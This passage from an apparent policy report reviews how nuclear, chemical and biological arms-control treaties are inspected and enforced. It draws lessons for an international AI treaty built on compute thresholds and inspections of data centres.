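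If inspectors find a problem that the state does not resolve, they report it to the Director General, who informs the Board of Governors. The Board's 35 member states can find a state in non-compliance by majority vote, and none of them has a veto. The Statute then requires the Board to report the state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, but the Board can delay this because the referral needs a separate vote. The Board can also withdraw the agency's technical help and suspend the state's rights as a member. Harsher measures depend on the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto them.

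### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place. At the same time, Iraq was working on enrichment in other buildings at the centre and at secret sites elsewhere. The inspectors had no routine right to enter those places, and they would have needed to know about them to ask for access.

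The IAEA discovered the programme only because Iraq lost a war. The ceasefire terms the Security Council set in April 1991 let inspectors go anywhere and use intelligence from governments. That June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away. The IAEA's Board found Iraq in non-compliance in July. Iraq had not yet enriched enough uranium for a bomb, but it had shown that a state could pass every routine inspection while building the means to make one.

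Governments then filled two gaps. Until 1992, a state had to send the IAEA the design of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could lawfully build almost the whole plant before telling the agency. In 1992 the IAEA's Board asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it, a rule known as modified Code 3.1. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, under which a state also declares its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle and its factories that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Under the protocol, inspectors may visit more locations, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

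The Protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but states with something to hide can decline. An AI treaty that let inspectors count chips only in declared data centres would repeat the design that failed in Iraq. Early notice of construction would help, because a large data centre under construction is easier to see than an enrichment hall was.

### North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in 1992, more than six years after the country joined the NPT. North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had produced about 90 grams. Inspectors analysed samples from the separation plant and concluded that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite pictures showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the process, and samples of that waste could have shown how much plutonium North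 Korea had left out of its declaration.

In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council. In May the Council, with China abstaining, only called on North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

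A 1994 deal with the United States got North Korea to stop its reactor and freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, again announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

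Inspectors in North Korea caught a false declaration within months of their first visit. But they needed the country's consent to carry out a special inspection, and the Security Council imposed no serious consequences for refusing. The IAEA has hardly used special inspections since, and its reluctance makes them a weaker deterrent than its formal powers suggest.

### Iran

An exile group exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. According to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt certain activities and then passed a series of sanctions resolutions. A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions, and Iran limited enrichment to 3.67% and accepted closer monitoring. But the United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later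 enriched uranium to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% that weapons require.

Few countries had as many inspectors as Iran. The IAEA carried out 493 inspections there in the year to June 2025, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана рассмотрит проект выхода из ДНЯО в срочном порядке*. The agency put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities, which is why Iran was commonly said to have enough for ten bombs if it enriched the material further.

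On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, according to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, the Iranian outlet Tabnak's copy of the IAEA's latest report. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

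The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia and China voted against, and both can veto sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). The same procedure led to sanctions in 2006, so its effect depends on whether the great powers agree at the time.

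In its report of 13 November, the IAEA wrote that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Inspectors cannot account for the material, though this does not prove that Iran has diverted any of it. By then they had lost track of the highly enriched stock for about 18 months, according to a statement by four Western governments in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The goal is to detect any diversion of such material within one month. Since February inspectors had worked only at the Bushehr power plant. They have never been inside an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared shortly before the 2025 war, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

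Drafters of an AI treaty should take Iran's objection to nuclear inspections seriously. Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* quotes the lawmakers' complaint that accepting supervision had "only become a tool for identifying and targeting" their country's assets. They offered no proof that inspectors had passed on targets. But attackers did bomb sites under safeguards, and Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that a state will resist inspections when it thinks the inspectors' knowledge could help an attacker. In November, Russia and China joined Iran in demanding credible guarantees against further attacks before full inspections resume. Iran was still a party to the NPT in October, although its parliament was considering withdrawal, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. Data centres are large and hard to move, so a government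 that handed over a list of them would want to know how they would be protected from attack.

### How sellers came to demand inspections

Many states accepted safeguards because they could not buy nuclear technology otherwise. Article III of the NPT forbids parties to export nuclear material, or equipment made specially for it, to non-nuclear states unless safeguards cover the material. The treaty does not list the equipment, so a group of exporting states, the Zangger Committee, published a "trigger list" in 1974 of items whose sale triggers safeguards.

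That year India, which had not joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device using plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1975 seven supplier states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France (not yet an NPT member), began to meet in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published common export rules in 1978. At first a buyer had to accept inspections only of what it bought and anything it made with those goods, so it could still run a secret plant elsewhere. In 1992, responding to Iraq's programme, the members made comprehensive safeguards a condition of sale. They also began to control dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools, which have both ordinary industrial and weapons uses.

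Buyers could refuse inspections, but only by going without reactors and fuel. Suppliers could easily join the group and bend its rules, which are not binding under international law and which each government applies through its own export licences. In 2008 the members exempted India at Washington's urging, although India still did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan also bypassed the supplier groups by building a network of middlemen that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

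Making sales conditional on inspection may work better for AI chips than for nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. With so few sellers, an inspection condition is harder to evade. The paper proposes that only states with a certified system of AI regulation be allowed to import advanced chips. As with reactors, though, sellers lose this influence over a buyer that learns to make its own.

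### How Washington and Moscow inspected each other

IAEA inspectors have never counted the great powers' weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's instead. This had one advantage over using an agency, because if one side blocked inspections, the other could do the same.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them while the other side's inspectors watched. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk was hard to monitor because it made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one. American inspectors settled outside the factory and watched its gates around the clock. They measured large shipments and could X-ray some of them. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This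 perimeter monitoring let each side check what left a factory without entering the production halls and learning how the other built its missiles.

START I, signed in 1991, limited long-range nuclear weapons. Satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile, so the treaty assigned a fixed number to each missile type. Fifty missiles of a type assigned ten warheads counted as 500 warheads, whatever they actually carried. The two sides accepted this less accurate count because both could verify it.

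New START, in force from 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). Its rules were more exact for missiles. Inspectors chose a missile at a base and counted its warheads, which the host could keep under covers that hid their design. Each missile also had its own identification number, which made it harder to show the same one twice. Bombers still counted as one warhead each, although they could carry many more.

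New START's inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, well before the treaty expired. In 2023 Russia formally refused them and stopped exchanging data. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both sides said they still observed the limits. WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* reports that Washington accused Moscow of blocking inspections but never of exceeding the limits. The United States could still track Russian missiles and bombers with satellites and other intelligence, which states call national technical means. There is no good equivalent for monitoring a training run inside a data centre.

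New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year. Trump at first called this a good idea, but later turned it down and asked for a better treaty that would include China. China refused because its arsenal is much smaller, with about 600 warheads against roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), by the arms control experts Lewis and Stein, discusses a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By the end of that period the United States had still not accepted Russia's offer, as Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported on 5 August.

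When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Liang (2026), in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, found no steps towards limits in their joint statement, although Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. Kimball (2026), in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, calls the result "woefully insufficient" and notes that no negotiations are under way. Some Cold War measures survive between Washington and Moscow, including advance notice of missile launches and round-the-clock crisis centres. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that China might join these first. More ambitiously, it proposes that all three countries voluntarily observe the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China might accept that limit because, as Jeffrey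 Lewis has noted, it is unlikely to exceed 700 even with every launcher full.

The nuclear record both supports and weakens the case for AI inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, were bitter rivals but let each other's officers into missile bases for decades. However, they started only after both had built enormous arsenals, and as of December 2026 no treaty limits either country's nuclear forces or provides for their inspection.

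### What carries over to AI

Belfield argues for borrowing from the nuclear regime because frontier training is so large and expensive that a regulator would have to watch only five to ten companies. Chips can be counted one by one, like sealed fuel rods, so inspectors would not face the measurement problem they have at a plant that handles plutonium in solution.

One can calculate a rough equivalent of a significant quantity for AI chips. Several governments have used 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need nearly 8,000 years to complete a run of that size, so about 8,000 hidden chips could finish it in a year, and about 95,000 in a month. Inspectors who visit less often should therefore worry about smaller numbers of missing chips.

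Physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs within fairly narrow bounds, but nothing comparable fixes how much compute a dangerous model needs. If better methods let developers reach the same capability with a tenth of the computation, 800 chips would be enough for a year-long project. Belfield concedes that the proposals would lose much of their point if algorithms improved greatly or if developers could spread training over many distant sites. A treaty body's best response would be to lower its thresholds as methods improve, but it would then have to inspect more and more ordinary computing, which would at some point become impractical.

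Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis titled their 2023 Chatham House commentary *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. One good reason for their view is that models can be copied. An inspector can notice that 8 kg of plutonium is missing, but someone who copies a model's parameters leaves the original in place. Supporters of the nuclear model can answer that bomb designs and centrifuge drawings spread too, and that the nuclear regime still slowed proliferation because it controlled material rather than knowledge. This answer works well for training, and for running a model on a very large scale, since both need many chips. It helps little once somebody has published or stolen a dangerous model that runs on a few machines. A treaty based on chips would have to prevent such a model from being built, or require developers to protect it like a weapon.

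Another difficulty is that civilian AI chips are easier to divert to forbidden uses than civilian nuclear fuel. Fuel for the Bushehr reactor contains about 4.5% uranium-235, and Iran would have to enrich it much further to use it in a bomb, which gives inspectors time to act and special enrichment plants to look for. A data centre could switch from answering customers' questions to a forbidden training run overnight, using the same chips. A treaty can still leave most users alone by exempting small clusters, much as the IAEA is less concerned with a laboratory's sample of uranium than with a tonne of it.

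*International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new bodies, warns that people who compare them to decades-old organisations often underestimate how much global governance has changed. States now tend to extend existing bodies rather than found new ones, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements. Nuclear inspections also developed slowly, with half a century between the Baruch Plan and the Additional Protocol. Belfield replies that the path can be gradual, starting with national rules on large training runs. That is reasonable if AI advances slowly enough for governments to learn from a failure like the one in Iraq.

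The hardest objection to the nuclear model is that the NPT worked in large part because the five strongest military powers exempted themselves from inspection and then pressed everyone else to accept it. An AI treaty on those terms would leave out most of the activity it was supposed to control, since the United States and China lead the field. Supporters can point out that the United States and the Soviet Union did admit each other's inspectors, at Votkinsk and in Utah. A drafter could combine the two models, with American and Chinese inspectors checking each other and an international agency checking everyone, including those two. The agency's access to American and Chinese data centres should then be negotiated first, because other governments have already lived under one treaty, the NPT, that promised them equality later.

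## How the ban on chemical weapons is enforced

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every party to give up its chemical weapons and admit inspectors. It makes no exception like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. The convention opened for signature in 1993, entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 parties. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties, according to the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), which the World Federation of United Nations Associations wrote for students.

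Poison gas is made from some of the same ingredients as plastics, ink and pesticides, which private companies produce in thousands of plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention had to ban one use of these chemicals without shutting down the industry. An AI treaty would have to do much the same with data centres, so the convention is probably its closest model.

### A ban defined by purpose

The treaty banning chemical weapons defines them by purpose. Any toxic chemical, and any precursor (an ingredient for making one), counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion. The drafters chose it because a chemist could easily get round a list of forbidden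 chemicals by inventing a poison that was not on it. A list would also have caught useful products such as chlorine, which purifies drinking water but which armies used as a weapon in 1915.

Inspectors cannot observe intent directly, so they infer it from how much of a chemical a laboratory holds. A few grams of nerve agent could plausibly be for testing gas masks, but a tonne could not. Purpose also determines whether the use of tear gas is legal. Police may use it against rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

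The convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what states must declare, how closely inspectors check and who may buy the chemicals. They do not define what is banned, as Rautenbach and Kumar, two officials of the treaty's organisation, point out in *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | sarin, mustard gas, ricin | thiodiglycol (textile dyeing), DMMP (flame retardant) | phosgene (plastics), triethanolamine (cosmetics, cement) |
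| Civilian use | little or none | some, but not in large commercial quantities | often in large commercial quantities |
| Sale to non-parties | banned | banned since April 2000 | allowed with a certificate of end use |

No party may produce more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals a year, according to OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*. The parties first changed Schedule 1 in 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents, a year after somebody used one in the English city of Salisbury. Novichok weapons were already illegal under the treaty's general definition of a chemical weapon, even though the schedule didn't list them. A compute threshold could serve the same purpose in an AI treaty as the schedule does here. States would declare training runs above the threshold, and a broader definition would cover dangerous systems trained below it.

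### Declarations, inspections and national law

Each party declares any chemical weapons and weapons plants it has had since 1946. Every year it also declares the civilian plants that handle scheduled chemicals above set amounts, and those that make more than 200 tonnes of most other organic chemicals. Inspectors visit some of these plants to check them against the declarations. They give 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours' notice for a Schedule 3 plant.

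Industry helped to shape these rules, which protect it from too many visits. For Schedule 3 plants and plants with unscheduled chemicals, the annual limit for each country is three inspections plus 5% of the number of sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. Inspectors therefore see a smaller share of a larger industry, since they can make up to eight visits a year in a country with 100 such sites but only 20 in a country with 1,000.

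Nearly 5,000 industrial sites were open to inspection in 2019, the last year before the pandemic, and inspectors carried out 241 inspections. At that rate, they would visit the average site about once every twenty years, although they visit plants with the most dangerous chemicals much more often. Frontier AI training can finish within months, so an AI inspectorate would need to visit sites far more often, but it would also have far fewer large sites to cover.

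The convention binds states, so each of them must pass criminal laws that bind its companies and citizens. These laws vary in strength. Pakistan's law, reproduced by the human rights site Derechos, punishes the gravest offences with up to 25 years in prison, but producing or trading toxic chemicals outside the permitted purposes carries a fine of at most 10,000 rupees, well under $100. Private owners can also slow inspectors down by refusing access. In the United States, officials need a separate criminal warrant for each owner who refuses, as Tucker (2002) reports in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a record of a workshop at which 28 experts talked through an imaginary inspection.

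### The organisation

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has three organs. All 193 parties sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which meets every year and makes the most important decisions. The Conference elects 41 of them to the Executive Council for two-year terms. The Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors, and Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, has led it as Director-General since July 2026. No state has a veto in any of these bodies.

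The organisation depends on its members' money. Dallafior told the Conference on 23 November that members had not paid about €20 million for 2026, roughly a quarter of the budget, which implies a total of around €80 million. She asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December, according to *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency TASS. Members of an AI treaty could likewise weaken its inspectorate by not paying, without voting against any inspection. A reserve fund, or a levy on data centres, would make this harder.

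### A challenge inspection, step by step

Routine inspectors go only to declared sites, but any party may demand a challenge inspection of any place under another party's control. The requesting party may first ask the other for an explanation, which the other must give within ten days, but this step is optional. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, both on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contain the rules.

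1. The accusing state sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. It names the country, the suspected breach and the grounds for suspicion. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and picks a team that includes no nationals of either state.
2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. This takes three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. A member who stays away therefore helps the inspection to go ahead.
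3. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches its point of entry, usually an airport.
4. The host may accept the boundary that the accuser has drawn around the site or propose a wider one. It must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of arrival. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours later, the host's boundary stands.
5. The host records the vehicles leaving the site from the twelfth hour, and the inspectors take over when they get there.
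6. The host must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. Under "managed access" it may cover equipment, log off computers or let inspectors choose only a sample of the buildings. It must then make every reasonable effort to prove in some other way that the hidden part is innocent.
7. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more.
8. The team delivers a preliminary report within 72 hours of its return and a final one within 30 days of the inspection. The Council then considers whether the accused broke the rules and whether the accuser abused its right.

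The boldest part of the enforcement system is the voting rule, under which an accused state must accept an inspection unless 31 governments vote within 12 hours to stop it. North Korea, by contrast, was able to keep the IAEA out of two suspected sites by refusing access. The treaty text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reverses the chemical weapons ban's presumption in favour of inspection.

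The timetable favours the accused much more. Five days, including the notice period, may pass between the naming of a site and the inspectors' entry. Inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site, and Tucker's experts noted that staff could drive away with incriminating documents. Similarly, a data centre employee could leave with a copied model on a pocket-sized drive.

### Why no state has asked for one

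The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) confirmed that no party had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. No request has become public since the update.

By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. Tucker gives as reasons political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear that the accused would demand an inspection in return. An accuser also risks embarrassment, because inspectors are unlikely to find clear evidence such as a shell filled with a chemical agent, and a violator can present an inconclusive report as proof of innocence.

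Governments have also used easier alternatives to challenge inspections. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain, Germany and Malaysia under other articles of the convention or decisions by its members. A state can invite experts to examine an attack on its own territory without demanding access to another country's. This probably does more than fear of retaliation to explain why states have not requested challenge inspections in recent years. But these missions mostly investigate chemicals that have already been used, whereas challenge inspections were meant to find weapons before their use.

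*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested such an inspection in April 2018, instead of bombing Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. A request would have put the burden on Syria to open a named building, but it would not have got inspectors inside if Syria had refused.

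Nobody can tell how many would-be violators the unused procedure has deterred, though it did not deter Syria. It also has practical gaps. As of May 2025, 51 parties had not designated the points of entry that inspectors would use, and 107 had supplied no record of radio frequencies for them. Nor may the Secretariat act on its own suspicions. In October 2025 the Director-General reminded the Council that the Secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" (OPCW, 2025). An AI treaty could let its technical staff open a case, so that no government would have to accuse another in public.

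### Trade with non-parties

Trade rules are looser for chemicals with more civilian use. Parties may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other parties, only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and must normally notify the OPCW 30 days ahead. The recipient may not pass them on. Parties may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties. This ban began three years after the convention entered into force, which gave other states time to join. A non-party can buy Schedule 3 chemicals if its government certifies who will use them and for what.

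Rautenbach and Kumar, who both worked for the OPCW, write that these measures have promoted membership, but they give no evidence. There is some reason to believe them, because American chemical companies urged the Senate to approve the convention in 1997, partly because they expected to lose exports if the United States stayed out. But the banned chemicals are little traded, and Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out for a quarter of a century despite the trade ban. Syria joined to avoid air strikes. The evidence that trade pressure works is weaker here than for the Montreal Protocol, whose parties restricted trade in products that nearly every country used.

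These rules are harder to enforce because the importing and exporting states often declare different amounts for the same trade. This happens when customs officers classify mixtures differently, a shipment leaves in one year and arrives in the next, or somebody confuses the units. The Secretariat then writes to both governments and asks them to resolve the discrepancy. Numbering AI chips individually would avoid most of these errors.

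### Destroying the declared weapons

Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia held about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. OPCW inspectors watched the destruction, and the United States destroyed its last declared munition in July 2023. No other treaty has eliminated an entire declared class of weapons of mass destruction under international inspection.

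Destroying the declared weapons took much longer than planned. The original deadline was 2007, and the convention allowed extensions only until 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The other parties imposed no penalty. That seems sensible, since both countries kept destroying weapons in front of inspectors and had little to gain from delay. Japan still has to remove the chemical weapons its army left in China in the Second World War. It has missed four deadlines and may miss the next, in 2027, according to the Chinese delegation in Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

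All these figures cover only what governments chose to declare.

### Syria

Rockets filled with sarin reportedly killed more than 1,000 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, on 21 August 2013. Syria joined the convention within weeks, under American and Russian pressure and to avert air strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. The UN Security Council ordered Syria to declare and destroy its whole arsenal. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation destroyed, mostly outside the country.

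Inspectors soon doubted Syria's chemical weapons declaration and raised 26 issues with it. President Bashar al-Assad's government amended it 20 times without satisfying them. Nineteen of the issues were still open in June 2025, according to *UN Hails New Era Of Cooperation Over Syria's Chemical Weapons Stockpile* (Mishra, 2025).

Chemical attacks continued as well. The Security Council had threatened Syria with sanctions or force if it did not comply, but either would have needed a further resolution, which Russia, Syria's ally, could veto. In 2015 the Council agreed on a joint team of UN and OPCW investigators to name the attackers. The team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate later that year.

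Other governments then took the matter to the OPCW's Conference, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 it voted 82 to 24 to let the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The first report, in April 2020, blamed the Assad regime for two sarin attacks on Ltamenah in 2017. As al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) observes, Syria must either have hidden sarin in 2013 or made more afterwards. OPCW members told Syria to declare the facilities involved. It did not, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and to sit on the Council.

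The Conference had shown that a majority can bypass a veto in the Security Council, but the suspension came four years after the attacks, and losing Syria's vote in The Hague did Assad very little harm. Hathaway and Shapiro's theory of exclusion predicts this result, because the Conference had nothing to withhold that Assad needed.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (AP, 2026). Some of the rockets were the type used in Ghouta (UN News, *Syria*). Syria then added a production facility and two storage facilities to its declaration, according to its foreign minister (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, and 67 states sponsored the decision (Abdulghany,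 *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*).

In August OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The bombs belonged to a category that covers unfilled munitions and equipment, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*, so they were a small part of the problem. The OPCW suspects that Syria has about 100 sites beyond the 26 it declared in 2013, and land mines and missing records slow the search for them.

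The inspectors' doubts had been correct for more than a decade, but, as in Iraq in 1991, they reached the hidden programme only after the government had lost a war. Inspectors who detect that a declaration is false still need a way to make the state correct it.

### Russia

Britain calls Russia the gravest threat to the convention. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* accuses Russian operatives of the Novichok attack in Salisbury, which led to the death of Dawn Sturgess. It also says the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a similar agent in 2020 and "highly likely" killed in 2024 with the toxin epibatidine. Russia denies such accusations.

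The newest evidence comes from a national report Ukraine published in November, which concludes that Russian forces use riot control agents on the battlefield. According to Britain, the Secretariat has confirmed that the report's methods meet the Secretariat's standards. The OPCW itself has not named Russia as responsible, and Britain wants the parties to let it do so. The parties' 2018 decision created a standing team to name attackers only for Syria. Elsewhere, the Secretariat can offer expertise to a state that investigates attacks on its own territory.

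France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain used the convention's milder procedure on 5 March 2026, when they formally asked Russia for clarification. Russia answered eight days later, and France followed up in May, as OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records. None of the five has publicly demanded a challenge inspection.

The political consequences for Russia have been modest. It lost its seat on the Executive Council in 2023, when it fell one vote short, and its third attempt to regain it failed on 24 November 2026, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia (TASS, *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*). But it keeps its vote in the Conference and its right to trade in chemicals. The convention lets the Conference recommend collective measures against a violator and refer grave cases to the Security Council,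 where Russia has a veto. The convention's penalties are about as weak against a great power as those for nuclear violations.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines its ban by purpose, but it has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the Security Council. States are also supposed to exchange information about their laboratories each year, but many do not.

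The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, joined it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the programme's true size from defectors around 1990. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the treaty. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violators and expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets.

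The American objection was partly right. A weapons programme can grow a stockpile from a single vial, so an inspector learns little from measuring how much is stored, and defensive and offensive laboratories may hold the same germs. But the Soviet programme was so large that inspectors with a right to enter its factories would have had a fair chance of noticing it. Syria also hid chemical weapons from inspectors, but they could report publicly for years that its declaration was inconsistent.

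### Which devices suit AI

A large training cluster resembles a chemical plant in that it stands in one place, private owners run it for mostly lawful purposes, and inspectors can check it against what was declared. A finished model is more like a germ, since anyone with one copy can make more. Drafters can therefore borrow many of the chemical weapons rules for hardware, but far fewer for models.

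The chemical weapons ban's tiers of scrutiny, national criminal laws and presumption in favour of inspection would all carry over to an AI treaty. So would its rule that a host may limit laboratory analysis of samples to the presence or absence of listed chemicals. Inspectors can then learn whether sarin is there without learning the company's recipe. An AI inspector would ideally get an equally narrow answer, such as whether a computing job exceeded the compute threshold, but it is difficult to build an instrument that both sides trust to provide it.

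A ban based on purpose would work less well for AI. A chemist knows what sarin does before making it, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. An AI treaty that relied on intentions would miss a dangerous system that nobody meant to build, so it would also need limits on development itself.

Other enforcement methods work only because chemicals are physical. Laboratories can find the breakdown products of nerve agents in soil and blood weeks later, whereas the owner of a training run can delete its records. Inspectors can watch a tonne of mustard gas burn, but they cannot be sure that a deleted model has no copy elsewhere. Logging off computers is a reasonable precaution when inspectors visit a chemical factory, but in a data centre it would stop them from checking what they came to check. A challenge procedure for AI would have to require the host to preserve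 its logs and stored models from the moment it received notice, and it would have to get inspectors inside within hours.

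## Choosing what the treaty forbids

Most supporters of a treaty want above all to prevent superintelligence, but inspectors cannot measure it in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty (the MIRI draft), defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test for that. In Article I, the parties promise not to pursue or permit activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. Article II makes the promise checkable by treating any project that exceeds the draft's limits without permission as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

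The treaty therefore has to forbid something that inspectors can observe before the danger arises. The candidates are large training runs, dangerous abilities found in tests, release without a licence, particular uses, and certain kinds of research.

### Training above a compute threshold

Inspectors can apply a compute threshold before the model exists, and the owner of the data centre can check the developer's estimate against the chips and hours booked. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that most proposed agreements start from training compute. One proposal it describes would license developers for large training runs and require cloud companies to turn away anyone without a licence.

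The proposals agree much less about where to set the threshold. Their lowest thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that no choice will look right because most risks rise gradually, while a threshold is a sharp cutoff. For example, a run just below 10²⁴ FLOP is hardly safer than one just above it.

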